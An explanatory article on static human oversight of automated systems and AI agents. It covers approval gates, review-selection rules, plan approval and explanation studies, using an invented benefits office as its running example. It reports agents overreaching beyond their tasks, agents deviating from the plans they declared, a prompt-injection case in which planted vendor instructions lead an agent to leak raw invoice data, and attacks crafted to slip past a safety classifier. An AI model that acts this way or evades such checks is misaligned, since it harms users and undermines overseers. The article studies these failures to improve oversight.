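# Static human-in-the-loop oversight: reviewers, overrides, and why they do not learn or adapt

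## What makes human oversight static

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. It is a common recommendation in fields from health care to business software, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In the most familiar form, the system proposes a decision and a person approves or rejects it. Such oversight is static when the rule for what the person reviews stays fixed, the person's decisions do not change the system, and nobody can revise the system's goal through the oversight process.

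In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model that decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Every decision goes to a reviewer, the person who validates a system's outputs or proposed actions. Reviewers see, on average, 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. A reviewer must click "approve" before any payment or refusal leaves the office. This step is an approval gate, a point where the system must wait for a reviewer's yes or no. A reviewer who spots a mistake can override the decision by rejecting it and entering a different one. An override is any human act that rejects, stops, replaces or reverses what the system decided. The next morning, the office runs the same model with the same settings on the next 1,000 claims.

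In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives two reasons to employ human reviewers. The first is that a person can notice and correct misbehaviour, such as a credit-scoring system rejecting an adult because of a data-entry error in the applicant's age, which a human might catch from the photograph. The second is that a person can answer for the outcome, and Rahwan sees no alternative to that until somebody finds a way to punish algorithms. Accountability is a poor reason for oversight if reviewers can't also notice and correct misbehaviour. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for harm but lack the means to prevent it.

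### From undersea robots to permission prompts

Engineers were asking how much to leave to machines long before public offices used machine learning. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. They proposed what engineers now call levels of automation, a scale that runs from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything, with intermediate arrangements between. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so because the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but the book says the 1978 report never aimed to provide any.

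Sheridan also defined supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets it up, monitors it and intervenes. In the wording that Rahwan quotes, the operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", which runs its own control loop with the task. If an undersea arm keeps dropping a bolt, its operator can rewrite its instructions. A reviewer in the invented benefits office receives information all day but does no programming. On paper, one of the oldest versions of human supervision was therefore less static than a modern approval queue of this kind.

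Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three traditions behind the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm, like a pilot watching an autopilot. This job gets harder as the automation improves, which is one of Bainbridge's (1983) "ironies of automation". In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop has an especially long history there because, as Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, it bears on whether a use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the person supplies training data by labelling images, marking errors and rating answers.

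A person overseeing a software agent can have all three roles. An agent here is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person specifying each one. Developers design such agents to ask the user for approval along the way. A user who allows a coding agent to delete a folder is guarding against an accident and authorising an act, and may also be producing training data. The same user also wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues see the line between user and overseer blurring here, and the comparison with the invented benefits office supports their view, since the reviewer there is not the person whose claim is waiting.

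### In the loop and on the loop

Mitchell and colleagues define human-in-the-loop broadly, to mean that people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. This definition fairly reflects how people use the term, but it means that a promise of "a human in the loop" in a contract or safety case guarantees very little. Baum and Laux give two examples of what the term covers: an annotator who repeatedly labels the cases a learning system flags as least certain, and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

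Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal question: would the process produce a decision without this person? If it would not, the person's contribution is necessary and the design is human-in-the-loop. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. If the system goes ahead by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override what it would do, the design is human-on-the-loop. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

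This break falls between levels 5 and 6 in the version of the levels of automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but for Baum and Laux the person now has a different kind of role. Suppose that every reviewer in the invented benefits office is off sick. At level 5, 1,000 claims sit in a queue and nobody gets paid, whereas at level 6 all 1,000 decisions go out, including the 20 wrong ones.

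A person who looks at a decision without intervening is hard to classify. If the process requires a sign-off, the decision cannot proceed without that person, however routine the sign-off has become. If it requires none, letting the decision through did not causally affect it. Baum and Laux add that this watching still has value, because the watcher would have stopped a bad decision. Once a person on the loop does intervene, that person becomes necessary for that one outcome, so on-the-loop and in-the-loop designs can look identical during an override.

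Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of "the process". Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. So the question has no answer for the car as a whole, and probably none for most large systems.

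The ambiguity has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a natural reading is that a person must take part in the decision. A perfunctory approval step can satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act asks for systems that people can effectively oversee. According to Baum and Laux, this requires a corrective role and the preparation and capacity to use it. They reserve "human oversight" for that corrective role, so someone who must approve every output is part of the process, not its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues use the term more loosely and count validating outputs as oversight, which is closer to how people who build approval queues talk. The strict usage makes it easier to see that although every claim in the invented office has a reviewer, possibly nobody is looking at the 1,000 decisions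 together. Baum and Laux allow that one person may have to both approve outputs and oversee the process, and suggest a structurally independent overseer at another level of the organisation to compensate.

### Three tests

Both a gate and a switch can supply a learning system with corrections or with nothing, so three further questions are needed to determine whether oversight is static.

The rule for what gets reviewed is fixed if the results of review never change it. The rule may be "everything", "every tenth case" or "every payment above a certain sum". An office that sent more housing claims to review because reviewers kept overturning them would not have a fixed rule. Neither would a design with adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change.

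Human oversight is static when the reviewer's decisions leave the system unchanged. Gaube and colleagues list several kinds of intervention: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. They place these in different layers of an organisation. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report works in the real-time layer, and the correction affects only that patient's case. A designer who watches for declining accuracy across many patients and eventually retrains the model works in the systemic layer, and the retraining affects all later cases. Reviewers can make many corrections in the real-time layer without changing the system if those corrections end up in a log that nobody reads.

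*Is the goal closed to revision from within the loop?* Rahwan describes the human in the loop as someone who keeps a system to common, uncontested goals, such as landing a plane safely. Where people disagree about the goal, he thinks a human controller is not enough, and he proposes a broader mechanism for negotiating it, which he calls society-in-the-loop. People may well disagree about the goal of benefit decisions. A reviewer in the invented office may come to believe that wrongly refusing a claim is far worse than wrongly paying one. She can override individual refusals for that reason, but her screen has no field for recording the belief itself.

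Applied to three common arrangements, the tests give different results.

| Arrangement | What gets reviewed | Effect of a human decision on the system | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-approval queue (the invented office) | Every decision | None | Closed |
| Spam filter trained by user reports | Whatever users notice and report | Reports change later filtering | Closed on paper; the working definition of spam can drift |
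| Coding agent with permission prompts | Certain kinds of action, by a rule the user may be able to loosen | Can redirect the current task; changes the model only if the developer trains on it | The task is open; what training built in is not |

The claims queue is static on all three counts, but the spam filter is not. Rahwan uses the filter as an everyday example of a human in the loop, since each person who marks a message as spam helps a learning algorithm improve. He calls it an active learning system, but he uses the term loosely, because in active learning the system chooses which cases it wants labelled, and here the users choose. By Baum and Laux's causal question, though, these users are on the loop, because the filter sorts the mail whether or not anybody reports anything. The spam filter therefore learns with people on the loop, while the benefits office doesn't learn even though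 it has people in the loop. A procurement document that specifies only where the person stands doesn't establish whether the system learns.

Even the filter's goal is not completely fixed. If enough users report a newsletter they once signed up for, the filter may start to treat it as spam. This changes the filter's working definition of spam, although no user decided to change it or could have proposed a new one.

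The coding agent is the hardest to classify. A rule determines which actions need the user's approval. If the tool allows standing approvals, which authorise later actions without a new decision, the user can change what gets reviewed, usually by reducing it. A refusal can steer the agent for the rest of the session, but it does not alter the underlying model, which may well propose the same action in the next session. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's interactions with such systems can be used for further training, so the second test depends on what the developer does with the data, which the user may have no way of knowing. On the third test, the user is better off than the benefits reviewer because the user can restate the task at any time.

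Much of what is called human-in-the-loop does learn. Interactive machine learning uses people's feedback to improve a model as they work with it, and people labelled the data sets behind the advances in computer vision. The complaint that human-in-the-loop systems never learn is fair for deployed approval steps like the claims queue, where the organisation wanted a check and built no way for the system to learn from it.

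Some cases fall in between. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. That feedback could in principle have gone straight back into the model, but the team used it for only one update. The lecturer held it back because he or she wanted to know how good it was and how it might change the assistant before students used the updated version. This was reasonable, but it meant the tutors could not see whether their work made any difference. A redesigned interface improved other parts of the job but left the tutors with the same doubt, and Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem was the oversight, not the interface.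 Eight tutors on one course are a small base for a general claim, but the case does show that the second test is a matter of degree, since the model was updated from feedback, though far less often than a spam filter is.

Static approval steps have three limitations. First, reviewers often see what the system proposes but cannot reliably tell how it reached that proposal. Second, the system does not learn from human input, so an override corrects one case but leaves the cause of the error in place. Third, the review step does not adapt when the cases, rules or goals change, so reviewers keep checking for what mattered when it was designed.

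## Choosing which decisions a person must approve

Anyone who builds an approval gate has to choose which decisions need a person's approval. The simplest rule is to require it for every decision, but that takes a lot of staff time. In the invented benefits office, reviewing 1,000 claims a day at one minute each takes 16.7 hours, or a little over two reviewers working 7.5 hours each. A minute is long enough to compare the income on the form with the income on a payslip. If the reviewer needs five minutes to read the whole file, the total rises to 83.3 hours, and the office needs more than eleven people who do nothing else.

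An office that automated its decisions to save labour will probably not hire eleven people to check them. It can instead spend less time on each claim or review fewer claims. Suppose a fixed rule sends only the riskiest 100 claims to review, which contain 12 of the day's 20 errors. At five minutes each, the review takes 8.3 hours, and the reviewers don't see the other 8 errors.

| What goes to a reviewer | Reviewer hours a day, at five minutes a claim | Errors a reviewer sees | Errors nobody sees |
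|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 83.3 | 20 | 0 |
| The riskiest 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 8 |
| The 100 the model is least sure of | 8.3 | Those where the model was wrong and unsure | Those where it was wrong and confident |
| 100 at random | 8.3 | 2 on average | 18 on average |
| The decision rules, before the day's run | The time it takes to read the rules | None directly, though a bad rule may show | Every slip in applying the rules |

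Under the risk rule, reviewers find 1.4 errors per hour of reading, compared with 0.24 when they read everything. Reading the other 900 claims would take another 75 hours and turn up 8 more errors, or more than nine hours of reading for each one. Whether that is too long depends on what the wrong decision does to the claimant, and it may not be if the decision stops someone's rent money.

### Reviewing everything, or only what looks risky

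These figures count the errors that reach a reviewer, who may still approve them. Yan (2026) compared several gates on this point in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the study, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The group that had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach in 142 seconds, about eight seconds an action. Another group saw only the 10 actions that a language model had picked out as needing a person. These included all seven that went too far, but the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, in 120 seconds.

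Removing eight harmless actions saved some time but did not make people noticeably better at judging the rest. Similarly, a good risk rule in the benefits office sends 12 errors to a reviewer but does not guarantee that the reviewer will stop them. Yan's percentages probably overstate the failure, though. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. That counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many users would be glad of it. The day was also scripted, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

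Yan had the remaining participants write the rules themselves. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions. Their rules cut the prompts from 18 to 10.9 a person, but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who saw everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

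The cost of human review still pushes organisations to review only some decisions. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding on a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25 per cent for tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. These figures cover one workflow and come second-hand from a software vendor. The piece recommends choosing which decisions to escalate based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

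Value is the easiest of these criteria to turn into a rule, but for benefits such a rule misses wrong refusals. If only payments above a certain sum go to review, a refused claim never does, because it pays nothing.

A risk score avoids that gap, but someone still has to decide what counts as risky. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to argue that the stakes of an output depend on how it is used later. A summary of an incident report is routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. They add that many small uses, each below the threshold, can together change what a police force knows and how it decides. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. In the benefits office, the same approach would bring back the 83.3 hours. It seems more practical to apply the threshold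 to the later decision, so that a supervisor has to read the original report before closing a safeguarding case, even if the summary looked routine.

For software agents, the rule can depend on the action itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action of the company's coding agent and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. All other actions run without human approval. A blocked action may never reach the user, because the agent often finds a safer alternative by itself. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to manual approvals. The classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

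Some gates let a person do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two types of gate on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. "User confirmation" is a plain approval, while "return of control" lets the person change the parameters or add context before the action runs. The same document cites Anthropic's measurements of agent use, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from the gate to the switch, since they choose when to check on the agent.

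### Uncertain cases and random samples

Sending a person the decisions a model is unsure of works only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Yan tested this on a language model that sorted 120 software tools by what they could do, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" could cover tools the user had never heard of. In a simulation of such bans, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. When a person reviewed the low-confidence classifications, the share that could pass without review fell only to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools had scored below the confidence threshold, and the model made most of its dangerous mistakes with high confidence.

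The hypothetical benefits office would have the same problem if its model mistook gross pay for net pay. The model might make that mistake on every payslip with high confidence, so none of the affected claims would enter the queue of uncertain claims.

Stated confidence may not be the best signal. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the classifier ten times each. Five got different action labels on different runs, and not all five scored below the threshold. Checking for disagreement between runs would have flagged them, taking computing time but not reviewers' time. It would not help with the payslips, which the model misreads the same way every time.

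A random sample does not depend on the model's judgement. Reviewing 100 random claims takes the same 8.3 hours, but they contain only 2 errors on average, and none on roughly one day in eight. Sampling therefore stops very few errors, but it lets the office estimate the error rate across all 1,000 claims. A manager who sees only the riskiest 100 learns that 12 were wrong but cannot tell whether the other 900 contain 8 errors or 80. This makes sampling more useful as an audit alongside another rule than as the only way of choosing which claims to review.

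### Approving a plan or approving each action

When an agent carries out a multi-step task, a person can approve each step, stop the agent at checkpoints, or approve a plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through permission prompts. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in that interpretation. Plans may also deserve more objections. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it without having caught an error, because they would rather do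 things in another order or because reading it made them realise what they wanted.

A 3% rejection rate could equally come from an inattentive reviewer or a perfect one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted for them, which suggests that inattention at least partly explains the rejection rate for prompts. Anthropic reports no similar test with flawed plans, so the only evidence that reviewers scrutinize plans better is the rate at which they reject them.

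The rates are also per item. A developer who reviews one plan and 50 prompts in a session would, on average, reject 0.39 plans and 1.5 prompts. Most interventions would come from the prompts, so requiring approval only for the plan would prevent most of them.

An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that people judge plans well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes. But in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse, and plausible plans could mislead them into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The agent used GPT-3.5, an early model. Newer models presumably write fewer bad plans, but the bad ones may be harder to spot.

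Even a perfect review of a plan doesn't check what the agent does afterwards. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that wrote plans and then carried them out in simulated households, on websites and in software repositories. It used a lenient measure, counting a plan as kept if its steps happened in the stated order, with any number of extra actions in between. The agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the task. Length made a large difference on one set of web tasks, where DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. The three were fairly small open models, and stronger agents may do better. But the measure ignores extra actions, which someone who approved the plan would want to know about.

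Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, found similar drift in 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it with a test, patch it and check the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step. These plans came from the agent's built-in instructions and no user had approved them, but an approved plan can fail in the same way because it is also just text the model reads. Nothing enforces it, and its influence may fade as error messages and file contents pile up. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. Oota and colleagues built software that forces the agent to follow the type of plan it has declared, which raised success on the household tasks from 48% to 92%. With that kind of enforcement, approving a plan comes closer to approving what the agent will do.

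Going back to approving single actions does not solve the problem, because some harm is visible only across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Midway, instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Reviewing the plan would not have caught this either, because there was nothing wrong with the plan.

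A reviewer needs the history to catch an unsafe request, and the history takes time to read. In a study with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a plain prompt. When they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, but the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing checkpoints, where an agent pauses for a person to confirm its work. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring cycle, in which people confirmed the work so far, looked for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Their model places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time spent confirming and redoing work. In a test with 48 participants, checkpoints cut completion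 time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Minimising time makes sense when a mistake only means redoing work, but an irreversible payment needs a checkpoint beforehand, even if that makes the task slower.

### When checking means doing the work again

Review saves labour only if checking an output takes less effort than producing it. Relins and Birks think this is not the case for much of the work that public services now want to give to general-purpose AI. These systems are built on large language models and will attempt any task someone can describe. When a narrow tool produces a risk score, the reviewer adds context that the tool lacks and decides whether the score makes sense. When a general-purpose system writes a summary or a case assessment, it does the analyst's own job. To find an error, the reviewer must either already know the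 correct analysis, which makes the system unnecessary, or repeat the work. Relins and Birks therefore call human-in-the-loop review of such tasks "conceptually incoherent".

Li (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Metis AI*. "Metis" is a Greek word for practical, contextual knowledge, and Li uses it for tasks that are hard less because information is missing than because people have conflicting views of what it means. One example is planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about the goals of care. A doctor who receives a finished recommendation has to make the whole judgement again while setting aside the system's framing of the case. Li wants the person to make such decisions with AI support, and accepts after-the-fact review only for well-structured tasks with occasional unusual cases.

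People can often recognise an error without knowing the right answer, so the claim does not hold in general. Anyone can see that a sudoku with two sevens in one row is wrong. Li mentions the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who submitted AI-written briefs that cited invented cases. Looking up a case to check that it exists takes far less time than writing the brief.

An agent's work is easier to check in software than in most fields. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that version control shows exactly what an agent changed, that tests check some of the code's behaviour automatically, and that developers can often reverse a failed change. But they also note that tests cover only part of the intended behaviour, that tests written by the agent can reflect its mistaken assumptions, and that a plausible change can introduce a security weakness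 that no test covers. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors even when they checked an agent's work against a verbose list of its steps.

The work a check takes seems to depend on the kind of error. A reviewer can check a false statement in a summary against the source in a minute, but has to read the whole source to find an omission, because the summary contains nothing to compare. In the invented benefits office, a reviewer can match an income figure to a payslip in a minute. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline takes the five-minute read, and by then the reviewer is making the decision again.

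Making a decision again can still be worthwhile. The dilemma that Relins and Birks describe is sharpest when a person reviews everything. An office that redoes 100 claims and lets 900 through still saves most of the work. Reviewers with their own expertise can also readily disagree with a machine. According to Li, oncologists rejected up to half of the treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had failed to account for things like patients' other illnesses and the local supply of drugs. A tool overruled that often doesn't save its users much work, but the oncologists were clearly not approving everything it recommended. For claims that require judgement, the office would probably do better to have the reviewer decide a sample before seeing the model's answers, and then compare the two.

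## Showing the reviewer what is being approved

A reviewer can judge only what is on the screen or what they have time to look up. Suppose the screen in the invented benefits office shows a claimant's name, the word "refuse", the phrase "income too high" and two buttons. The reviewer may not be able to see why the model reached that answer, what it left out, or what will happen after the click.

A reviewer who sees only "income too high" cannot tell whether the model used gross pay instead of net pay. The reviewer also cannot see whether another program, which treats every refusal as the end of all support, will stop the claimant's housing payment. If the claimant sent a second payslip showing that her hours had been cut, and the model never read it, the reviewer would not know. Even a full account of how the model used the first payslip would not reveal that a second one existed.

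A system can also leave out alternatives. A coding agent that asks to delete a folder may give a good reason (the disk is full) and describe the effect correctly, without mentioning that it could have compressed the folder instead.

Research on explainable AI has mostly dealt with the reasons for a model's answers, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out. Researchers have built models simple enough to read or generated accounts of how a complex model reached its answer. For people who supervise coding agents, the hidden effects of an action may matter more than the agent's reasons for it.

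### Approving a command without seeing its effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Users and researchers had posted 205 of them as issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. The team left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw not shown to have caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

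User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user's settings approved actions automatically, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

These counts are not failure rates, because nobody files a report when a prompt stops a bad command. Most of the reports also had other causes. The model contributed to 168, and the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and asks for approval, contributed to 218. Uninformative prompts played a part in only about 11% of the reports, but Zhong and colleagues argue that they also drive people to switch on automatic approval, since there is little point in reading them. That is plausible, though someone facing hundreds of prompts a session might do the same even if every prompt were clear.

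In one report, the user had to decide whether to allow "python3 setup.py". This command runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, with the user's own permissions. The code might install a package, delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, and the command would look the same in each case. By approving the command, the user authorises whatever the file contains when it runs, including lines that the agent or an attacker added a minute earlier. A careful user could read the file first, but it may call other files or download more code.

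Routine commands for building software carry the same risk. Zhong and colleagues describe a hypothetical project that depends on a malicious package. The agent asks to run "cargo build", which compiles the project. During the build, the package reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and changes the user's settings. The agent doesn't know about this either, so it can't warn the user.

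More detail in the approval prompt does not necessarily help the reviewer. When a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense line of chained shell commands. The one-word change would have been much easier to judge than the commands. The prompt also included an option never to ask again about "sed -i", which edits files in place. Choosing it could have approved later edits that had nothing to do with that word.

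Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows the user the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes back from the real files and lists what the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then keep or discard the changes. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, leaving the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), with fewer interruptions for the user.

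This works for changes to files, but reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files. Reviewers also have to judge emails and payments before they are sent, so the screen should show the message, the recipient and the contents of any attachment, not just its file name. In the benefits office, the screen should list every payment that will start, stop or change, and show the letter the claimant will receive.

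### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Several large experiments between 2018 and 2023 tested whether it helps to show reviewers the system's reasons, and the results were mostly disappointing. The experiments took place before most people had used a software agent.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature. When the model had only two features, people who saw these amounts were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

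The experiment also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced the apartment. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the internals no longer did any harm. In the fourth, a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model more, and seeing the internals no longer put them at a disadvantage. But the researchers already knew which apartments the model would get wrong, so they knew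 when to show the warning. A benefits office would have to detect unusual claims automatically, and reviewers might check claims without a warning less carefully.

An objection to many earlier studies was that the AI was much more accurate than the people, so any explanation that persuaded people to agree with it would raise their accuracy, even if they had stopped thinking. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Showing people the AI's answer and its confidence raised their accuracy to 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant difference.

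On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to trust it less.

Making people think before they see or accept an answer has worked better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think: they had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. Among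 the 199 people analysed, those who saw the suggestion straight away agreed with it 64% of the time when the AI picked the wrong ingredient, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more often than people with a plain one (27% against 8%), but less often than people with no AI (49%). Across all the questions, people were about equally accurate with plain and forcing designs, and more accurate with either than without AI.

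Professional training did not remove the problem either. In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made diagnoses from nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

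The explanations exposed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This didn't help, possibly because a diagnosis can be right even when the model's reason for it is bad. An elderly patient may have heart failure even if the model based its diagnosis on her bone density, so the clinician still has to work out what is wrong with her before rejecting it.

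*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with an explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, 15.7% of the total, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. Another of the eight found that one type of explanation improved people's understanding, satisfaction and trust, though greater trust is no benefit if the advice is wrong.

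Work from 2026 on software agents qualifies these results. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the full history helped people refuse unsafe requests. That history was evidence of what the agent had done and did not explain why.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Some explanations help people reject wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should reduce blind agreement only when it makes checking noticeably easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

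In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. Fifteen people saw a version in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. However, the sample was small, and a real system can rarely locate its own mistakes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

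Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. Their table of past research has 29 entries, each pairing a task with a type of explanation. In 21, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In three more, they did, but they also did so without the explanation. The explanation seemed to help only in the remaining five, which are the only ones Fok and Weld classify as allowing verification.

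This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own classification, which they made after the results were published. Knowing which explanations had worked could have influenced which ones they called verifiable. The maze studies are better evidence because they directly varied how hard it was to check.

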